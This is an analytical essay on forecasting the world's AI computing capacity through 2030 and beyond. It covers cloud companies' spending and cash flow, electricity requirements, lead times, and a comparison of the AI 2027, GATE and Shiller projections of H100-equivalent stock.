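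The companies made up the difference by cutting payments to shareholders and raising money from investors. Share buybacks fell 83%, to $13.6 billion. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt, and Microsoft priced $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bond sale since 2017. Even so, all five companies remained profitable in Epoch AI's analysis, and Meta held more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But Meta's shares fell 7% the day after it reported its results, and further expansion now depends more on what investors will tolerate.

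By the end of October, investors had not forced the big technology companies to cut back their spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, almost unchanged since July. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion, but it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late, not a shortage of money.

### What continued growth would cost

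Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improves by 30% to 50% a year. For the computing power sold each year to grow 2.5× annually, spending would therefore have to grow by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.3 = 1.92 a year at the low end of that range, or 2.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.67 at the high end. The table applies both rates to large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026, which Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts at $777 billion. The last column shows the five companies' operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026, scaled up to a full year and then increased by 23% a year. The table's figures are in trillions of dollars.

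| Year | Spending needed, 30% improvement | Spending needed, 50% improvement | Analysts' forecast of spending | Operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2027 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 2028 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2029 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2030 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Required spending would exceed cash flow by about $400 billion to $600 billion in 2027, an amount that some of the world's most valuable companies could perhaps raise in a year. In 2028, the gap would be $1.1 trillion to $1.8 trillion. By 2030, required spending would be roughly 5% to 10% of today's world economy, based on Epoch AI's estimate that $1 trillion is almost 1% of it.

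Analysts instead expect spending to level off after 2027 and the companies to be able to pay for it from their own cash again by 2029. Better chips would still raise the amount of computing power bought each year by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year between 2026 and 2030. Analysts have been too cautious before, and a flat forecast several years ahead may reflect uncertainty more than a belief that growth will stop. But even twice the spending they forecast for 2030 would be far less than 2.5-fold growth requires.

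The calculation assumes that the large cloud companies keep the same share of purchases and that the cost of buildings and power equipment rises along with the cost of chips. Smaller AI clouds and other businesses have recently increased their purchases faster, so they could pay for a larger share. They would also need financing, and most have weaker balance sheets than Microsoft or Alphabet.

### Electricity

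Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had tens of gigawatts of power capacity by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Leading chips do roughly 40% more computation per watt each year. With computing power growing 2.5× a year, each year's new chips therefore need about 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's (2.5 ÷ 1.4).

Epoch AI also describes the improvement in efficiency as a doubling every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. The difference compounds over time, so the table shows both rates. It starts from the 26 GW of IT power estimated earlier for all the chips sold by the end of 2025. We assume that the 13 million H100e added in 2025 needed about one kilowatt each, which is between the figures for a B200 and an H100.

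| End of year | IT power, efficiency up 40% a year | IT power, efficiency up 29% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 26 GW | 26 GW |
| 2026 | 49 GW | 51 GW |
| 2027 | 91 GW | 100 GW |
| 2028 | 165 GW | 194 GW |
| 2030 | 533 GW | 727 GW |

Even with the faster improvement, the total for 2030 would be 640 to 750 GW, including cooling and other building equipment. That is at least half of the United States' generating capacity in 2025, which Dean gives as 1,280 GW. Retiring every chip sold before 2026 would save only 26 GW. The chips added in 2030 alone would need as much IT power as about 230 campuses the size of Amazon's in New Carlisle.

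Power demand for 2027 looks more manageable, although it is well above Dean's forecast of 62 GW. Dean expected less power per H100e and a stock of 100 million H100e, whereas growth of 2.5× a year in additions would bring the stock to about 134 million.

Evidence from construction sites is fairly encouraging for the next year or two. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3× a year. That is faster than total capacity would have to grow, but growth in the largest site is little evidence of how many such sites the grid can supply. TSMC sent staff to check construction and power supplies at American data centres, and its chief executive said in October that the results were good. TSMC has a strong reason to check carefully, because it could be left with idle factories, but it also has a reason to reassure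 investors.

Electricity and money are likely to become harder to find at about the same time. Computing power per watt and computing power per dollar have improved at similar rates, so each dollar of chips still needs roughly the same number of watts. A company that doubles its spending on chips therefore needs about twice as much power to run them.

### Will the limits give way to investment?

Recent history suggests that they will. Packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years once customers were willing to pay for it. SpaceXAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years. TSMC announced its latest Tainan factory in October 2026 and plans to start production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Financing has also continued. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion in August 2026 and concluded that financing was unlikely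 to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading AI developers. Demand is also producing revenue. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year, and Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted business still to deliver.

Growth may instead slow because each further expansion takes longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning and use. Buying GPUs takes about half a year, building a large power plant two to three years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Investors unsure of their returns will want to see whether one expansion pays off before funding one ten times larger, so longer projects delay the next investment. In Epoch AI's example, a company with $15 billion of computing hardware would reach $1 trillion around 2035 instead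 of 2030, growing about 1.5× a year instead of 2.2×.

This slowdown hadn't appeared by late 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But some of that growth comes from OpenAI taking a larger share of the world's chips, so it is weak evidence against a slowdown. Investors could commit money before seeing returns, and governments could speed up permits. Epoch AI considered such possibilities and still expected a slowdown, though perhaps a smaller one.

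Long lead times are least likely to limit growth in 2027, because TSMC and the cloud companies have already begun many of the necessary projects. They are much more likely to limit it in 2029 and 2030, when sustaining growth would require factories and power plants that nobody has started yet and that would cost more than the cloud companies' present businesses can generate. Epoch AI argues that spending could keep doubling from $1 trillion a year only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Without that acceleration, growth in the computing power sold each year will probably fall to around 2× by 2028 and closer to 1.5× by 2030.

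## How starting stock and growth rate combine in long-run projections

If growth in chip sales slows as the limits on factories, money and power suggest, the world will own about a billion H100e at the end of 2030, fifty times the 2025 stock. The date of the slowdown affects that total much more than the starting figure. A slowdown one year earlier would reduce the total to about 660 million, and one a year later would raise it to about 1.45 billion. An error of 20% in the 2025 figures would change the total by at most 20%.

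Three published projections start from a stock of computing power but model its growth differently. The forecast for *AI 2027* extends trends in chip manufacturing for a few years. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, growth depends on how much investment in computing is worthwhile. Shiller's projection of digital minds has five scenarios in which growth ends at different dates.

### AI 2027: chip area times efficiency

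Dean calculates each year's additions from the amount of silicon in new AI chips and how much computing power that silicon provides:

annual additions in H100e = chip area produced, in H100-sized chips × performance per unit of area, relative to an H100

| Year | Chip area (H100-sized chips) | Performance per unit of area | Additions (H100e) | Stock at year's end (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 million | 0.66 | 2 million | 4 million |
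| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.90 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.40 | 60 million | 100 million |

Performance per unit of area grows about 1.35× a year, in line with its historical trend. Dean checked this rate against Nvidia's plans for Rubin, which Dean expected to be the standard chip three years after the H100. Rubin would be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times as much silicon, a 2.5-fold improvement per unit of area, or about 1.35× a year.

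Chip area grows about 1.65× a year. Dean expected the raw capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to double annually, but divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives 2.23, which Dean rounds to 2.25.

Dean also applies the factor of 2.25 to the stock. Starting from 10 million H100e in March 2025, this gives 93 million after two and three-quarter years, slightly less than the table's 100 million. Most of the difference comes from the *AI 2027* scenario's assumption that AI systems help design specialised chips in 2027, which raises performance per unit of area to 2.4 instead of 2.2. On 25 million H100-sized chips, that adds 5 million H100e. The other 95 million come from ordinary assumptions about the supply chain, so a reader can reject the scenario's predictions about AI and still use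 nearly all of the hardware forecast.

Dean's estimate of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 falls between Epoch AI's estimates of 20 million sold and 16 million in operation. Dean's forecast of 40 million for 2026 looks too low. If annual additions keep growing 2.5× a year, the rate in You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the world will add about 32 million H100e in 2026 and end the year with about 52 million. The total would pass 40 million in September.

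Another 2026 figure, which implies an even larger stock, is probably unreliable. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that Epoch AI's July survey covered sites with about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed computing power. That implies a total of 44 million, whereas the sales trend gives about 35 million by the end of July, including chips not yet running. The survey included sites under construction, so some of the 12 million may not have been in operation. The 27% may also have been too low, since Epoch AI put its coverage at 44% two months later.

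Dean's forecast is about a quarter too low compared with the 52 million H100e sold, which is the fairer comparison because Dean built the stock from chip production. The forecast is closer to the number of chips in operation, which will be about 41 million H100e at the end of 2026 if chips take three months to start running. Both of its growth factors seem to have been too cautious. Nvidia's dies grew faster than it assumed in number and computing power in the year to the third quarter of 2025, although the switch to Blackwell made the gain in computing power unusually large.

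An error of this size has little effect on dates. If additions still grew 2.5× in 2027, the world would reach 100 million H100e in early September of that year, about four months before Dean's date.

Dean's expectations for later years matter more. Dean expected a wafer shortage after 2027, which would slow growth in annual additions to about 1.7× (1.25 × 1.35) and bring the stock to 660 million H100e at the end of 2030. Extending the headline rate of 2.25× to the same date gives 1.14 billion, so a forecaster who took only the growth rate from *AI 2027* would get a total 70% higher than Dean's reasoning supports.

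Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, is a later forecast that draws heavily on Dean's work and includes the slowdown. Growth in AI computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, falls from about 2.2× a year in 2026 to 1.25× by 2031. Total capacity rises from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031, whereas the group behind *AI 2027* had earlier forecast 435 GW for 2030. The main reason for the slower growth is a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. About 700 of these machines could make 390 to 430 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031 if half their capacity went to AI. Computing power would grow much more than the twelvefold increase in gigawatts, because newer chips do more work per watt.

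### GATE: growth from investment

Epoch AI's GATE has no fixed growth rate. A hypothetical planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, chips, other capital, and research on hardware and software. The planner chooses the division that gives people the most valuable consumption over the long run. More computing power automates more work, which raises output and makes further investment possible. The stock of computing power then changes as follows:

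change in stock per year = *N* − 0.3 × *Q*

*Q* is the stock and *N* is the new computing power added per year. The 0.3 is the depreciation rate that Epoch AI took from the Titan supercomputer. Adding computing power quickly costs more than the normal price of chips, because the supply chain has to expand:

spending = *Q* ÷ (4 × 2 × *H*) × [(1 + 2 × *N* ÷ *Q*)⁴ − 1]

*H* is the computing power a dollar buys. The 2 is the number of years factories need to expand without extreme costs, and the 4 determines how steeply costs rise. When *N* is small compared with *Q*, the formula gives almost exactly *N* ÷ *H*, the normal price. When *N* is larger than *Q*, most of the money goes toward expanding quickly.

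Epoch AI set the starting values for 2025 from rough estimates:

- **Computing power per dollar:** An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and cost about $40,000. Over a year, that is about 8 × 10^17 operations per dollar, which Epoch AI rounds to 10^18.
- **Spending:** Large AI companies invested around $50 billion a quarter in 2024, or $200 billion a year.
- **Stock:** Two outside estimates put the world's capacity at about 10^29 and 3 × 10^29 operations a year. Epoch AI reduced this to 10^28 because AI developers couldn't use all of the hardware.

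GATE's starting stock of 10^28 FLOP per year is very low. It equals 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 320,000 H100s at 16 bits. The sales data give about 7 million H100e at the start of 2025, 22 times as much. Epoch AI deliberately reduced the starting stock tenfold, but GATE counts new chips at their full peak speed, so the stock and the additions are on different scales.

This affects the growth rate as well as the size of the stock. At the normal price, $200 billion would buy 2 × 10^29 operations a year, 20 times the starting stock. Building that quickly is so expensive in GATE that the money buys only 1.3 × 10^28, and the cost of rapid expansion takes up 94% of the spending. The table gives the initial growth rate for different starting stocks, with the other values unchanged:

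| Starting stock (operations a year) | Additions, as a share of the stock per year | Growth rate after depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 266% | 236% |
| 10^28 (default) | 128% | 98% |
| 10^29 | 52% | 22% |
| 2.2 × 10^29 (7 million H100e) | 35% | 5% |

With GATE's default starting stock, computing power would grow about 2.7× a year if the initial rate continued. That is close to the actual growth in 2025, when the stock roughly tripled and buyers spent about $196 billion on chips. With the starting stock implied by the sales data, $200 billion would barely replace the chips lost to depreciation. The low default seems to compensate for depreciation and expansion costs that are too high. Correcting the starting stock alone would make GATE less realistic, so anyone who changes it should also reconsider the other values.

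Computing power per dollar initially improves by 27.5% a year, and doubling research spending raises that rate only to about 30%. Progress slows as computing power per dollar approaches a ceiling of 100,000 times its starting value and as further improvements become harder to find. After a tenfold improvement, the rate would be about a third lower if research spending stayed the same. Better hardware affects only new chips, so older chips lower the average until they are retired.

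GATE also caps total computing power at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, because chips turn electricity into heat and the Earth can shed only so much. The highest total for 2050 in Shiller's scenarios is about 1/2,000 of that cap, and money, electricity and factories would limit growth long before heat did.

GATE's advantage is that growth can speed up or slow down for economic reasons. If AI automates a large share of work, spending that would look absurd in today's economy can be worthwhile in the model. But the planner normally knows in advance what AI will be worth, which real investors don't, so investment in GATE is probably too high, although an optional setting adds uncertainty. Each set of assumptions produces a different path, so a GATE result quoted without them is of little use to a reader.

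### Five scenarios for digital minds

Shiller assumes how much chips improve, how much spending grows and when both stop. All five scenarios start from 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The last column multiplies chip improvement by spending growth to give the factor by which annual additions eventually increase.

| Scenario | Computing power per dollar | Spending on chips | Final annual additions ÷ 2025 additions |
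|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | No improvement | No growth | 1 |
| Rather conservative | Doubles by 2030 and again by 2040 | 3× by 2030 | 12 |
| Moderate | Doubles three times by 2033 and once more by about 2038 | 10× by 2032, to about $1 trillion a year | 160 |
| Rather optimistic | Doubles six times by 2040 | 25× by 2035, to about $2.5 trillion | 1,600 |
| Highly optimistic | Doubles four times by 2031 and five more times by 2041 | 50× by 2041, to about $5 trillion | 25,600 |

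The growth factors in the next table follow from Shiller's totals. The last column adds the chips sold before 2025, which Shiller leaves out, to both the 2025 and 2030 figures.

| Scenario | 2030 (FLOP/s) | 2035 (FLOP/s) | 2050 (FLOP/s) | Growth factor per year to 2030 | Growth factor with earlier chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | 7.8 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
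| Rather conservative | 2.7 × 10^23 | 8.3 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.83 | 1.69 |
| Moderate | 6.2 × 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.16 | 1.99 |
| Rather optimistic | 7.1 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 2.23 | 2.05 |
| Highly optimistic | 1.06 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 2.41 | 2.22 |

The stock grows 1.43× a year even in the highly conservative scenario, where the market doesn't grow, because constant production adds to the stock every year.

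The highest total is 14 times the lowest in 2030 and 30,000 times the lowest in 2050. Much of this spread comes from differences in when growth ends. In the moderate and rather optimistic scenarios, annual additions initially grow at almost the same rate, about 1.8× a year, and the totals for 2030 differ by only 15%. By 2050 the totals differ twelvefold, because spending and chip performance keep growing for longer in the rather optimistic scenario.

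The market has so far grown faster than in any of the five scenarios. In the highly optimistic scenario, annual additions grow about 2.0× a year at first. That would bring the stock to about 47 million H100e at the end of 2026, including chips sold before 2025. The current trend suggests 52 million. If additions grew 2.5× a year until 2030, the total would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP/s, twice Shiller's highest figure for that year.

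Spending also started higher than Shiller assumed. A tenfold increase to $1 trillion implies that the world spent $100 billion on AI chips in 2025, about half of Epoch AI's estimate of $196 billion. If spending grew 70% a year from $196 billion, it would be close to $1 trillion in 2028, four years earlier than in the moderate scenario. But if it then stayed at $1 trillion, it would have grown only fivefold since 2025, and the final stock would be about half as large as a tenfold increase would produce.

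The published totals for 2050 are also higher than the stated assumptions imply. In the scenario without growth, the stock levels off at 7.9 times annual additions. Applying the same multiple to the rather optimistic scenario gives 1,600 × 7.9 × 1.3 × 10^22 = 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP/s, compared with 4.0 × 10^26 in the table. For the other growing scenarios, the totals in the table are 1.2 to 2 times those calculated this way. These differences are much larger than any error in the starting stock but much smaller than the gaps between scenarios.

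Electricity would be a serious obstacle in the higher scenarios. Shiller calculates that 1% of the world's power could run about 10^23 FLOP/s on current chips. If computing power per watt improves as much as computing power per dollar, the final stock would need about 20% of the world's current electricity in the moderate scenario and about 60% in the two optimistic ones. These figures cover only the chips, and a complete data centre needs two to three times as much. Shiller argues that power supply would expand if AI were lucrative enough. Such an expansion is plausible over 25 years but would be an enormous undertaking.

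The choice of scenario can change Shiller's conclusion about digital minds. If digital minds use 0.01% of all computing power and each needs as much as Llama 2 7B, the world could run 2.3 billion of them in 2050 in the moderate scenario, more than the 1.3 billion in Shiller's median estimate of demand. In the rather conservative scenario, it could run only 142 million. Computing power would then limit their number more than demand would, unless they received a larger share of it.

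### Which input matters most

If the stock grows at a constant rate, doubling the starting figure brings every later total forward by ln(2) ÷ ln(growth factor) years. The table compares that gain with the effect of the growth rate itself:

| Growth factor of the stock | Time gained by doubling the starting stock | Growth after 5 years | Growth after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21 months | 8-fold | 58-fold |
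| 2.0 | 12 months | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 2.5 | 9 months | 98-fold | 9,500-fold |
| 3.3 | 7 months | 391-fold | 153,000-fold |

Errors in the growth rate compound, so a small one can eventually have the same effect as a large error in the starting stock. Growth of 2.5× a year instead of 2× makes the total about three times as large after five years and nine times as large after ten. Over five years, halving the starting stock has the same effect as lowering growth from 2.5× to 2.18× a year. Over 25 years, it has the same effect as lowering growth to 2.43×, a difference too small for anyone to measure.

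The starting stock is also less uncertain than the growth rate. Counting only chips in operation at the end of 2025 gives a stock of 16 million H100e, while assuming that every designer's sales were underestimated might give 24 million, 1.5 times as much. Plausible growth rates range from 2× a year to the 3.3× in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which includes the surge of 2023. Starting from 20 million H100e, these rates give 640 million and 7.8 billion in 2030, a twelvefold difference.

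The date at which growth stops can matter even more. Suppose that annual additions grow steadily from 13 million H100e in 2025 and then stay constant, and that every chip lasts five years. The stock eventually settles at these levels:

| Last year of growth | Additions grow 1.5× a year | Additions grow 2× a year | Additions grow 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 150 million | 260 million | 410 million |
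| 2030 | 490 million | 2.1 billion | 6.3 billion |
| 2035 | 3.7 billion | 67 billion | 620 billion |

At 2.5× a year, one extra year of growth has a larger effect on the final stock than doubling the 2025 additions. Five extra years raise the final stock 98-fold, while assuming growth of 2.5× a year instead of 2× until 2030 raises it only threefold.

The stock that existed in 2025 doesn't affect the figures in this table, because those chips have retired by the time the total settles. The additions during 2025 do affect them, so for a projection to 2050, whether the world added 11 million or 13 million H100e that year matters more than how many older chips it had. Whether growth continues into the 2030s matters much more than either.

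The growth rate matters less when something else limits the final size of the stock. If electricity supply limited the world to a billion H100e, a stock of 20 million would reach that level in 4.3 years at 2.5× a year and in 5.6 years at 2×. The two rates would give quite different totals for 2028 but the same total for 2050.

### Extrapolating trends or modelling limits

The best argument for extrapolation is that forecasters have repeatedly expected supply to grow more slowly than it did. Dean considered the right bottlenecks, packaging and memory, but still expected slower growth than manufacturers achieved. Omdia's market forecast for 2030 proved too low within about a year. Companies respond to shortages by building factories, paying more and redesigning products. Extrapolating a trend automatically includes these responses, which a model of today's limits easily omits.

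Extrapolation also needs few inputs, so mistakes are easier to see. Readers can easily check whether sales grew 2.5× last year, but it would take some work to notice that GATE's starting stock and expansion costs offset each other.

A forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend. Applying Emberson's growth rate of 3.3× a year to the stock at the end of 2025 gives 66 million H100e a year later. That is about 25% more than the 52 million projected from current growth, while Dean's bottleneck forecast was about 25% less. Over one year, neither approach was clearly better.

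Extrapolation is indefensible over longer periods. If computing power per dollar improves by 30% to 50% a year and the stock grows 2.5× a year, spending on AI chips would have to pass today's world output of about $110 trillion sometime between 2035 and 2038. The stock would exceed GATE's heat limit in 2047. Growth must slow well before then, but the trend can't be used to predict when.

Models of limits suggest that growth will slow around 2028, because factories and power plants have long lead times and costs are rising relative to cloud companies' cash flow. The slowdown could also come earlier or later. Shiller describes the five scenarios as lower bounds because AI might speed up chip design or lead to a different kind of hardware. A financial crisis or a war over Taiwan could end growth much sooner.

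A reasonable compromise is to extend the trend while the factories already under construction can support it, then let growth slow. The table assumes that additions grow 2.5× a year through 2027, then more slowly, and that no chips retire:

| Year | Growth factor of additions | Additions (H100e) | Stock at year's end (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | 13 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 2.5 | 33 million | 53 million |
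| 2027 | 2.5 | 81 million | 134 million |
| 2028 | 2.0 | 163 million | 296 million |
| 2029 | 1.75 | 284 million | 581 million |
| 2030 | 1.5 | 427 million | 1,007 million |

Retiring every chip sold by the end of 2025 would lower the 2030 total by only 2%. The 2030 stock would need roughly 300 to 400 GW of IT power, depending on how quickly efficiency improves. This growth is somewhat faster than in Europe 2031, which forecasts about 370 GW a year later.

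At 16 bits, a billion H100e is about 10^24 FLOP/s, close to Shiller's highly optimistic total for 2030. But if annual additions stayed at their 2030 level and chips lasted five years, the stock would settle at about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP/s, almost the same as Shiller's rather conservative total for 2050. A path that looks optimistic in 2030 can therefore look conservative by 2050 if additions stop growing in the 2030s.
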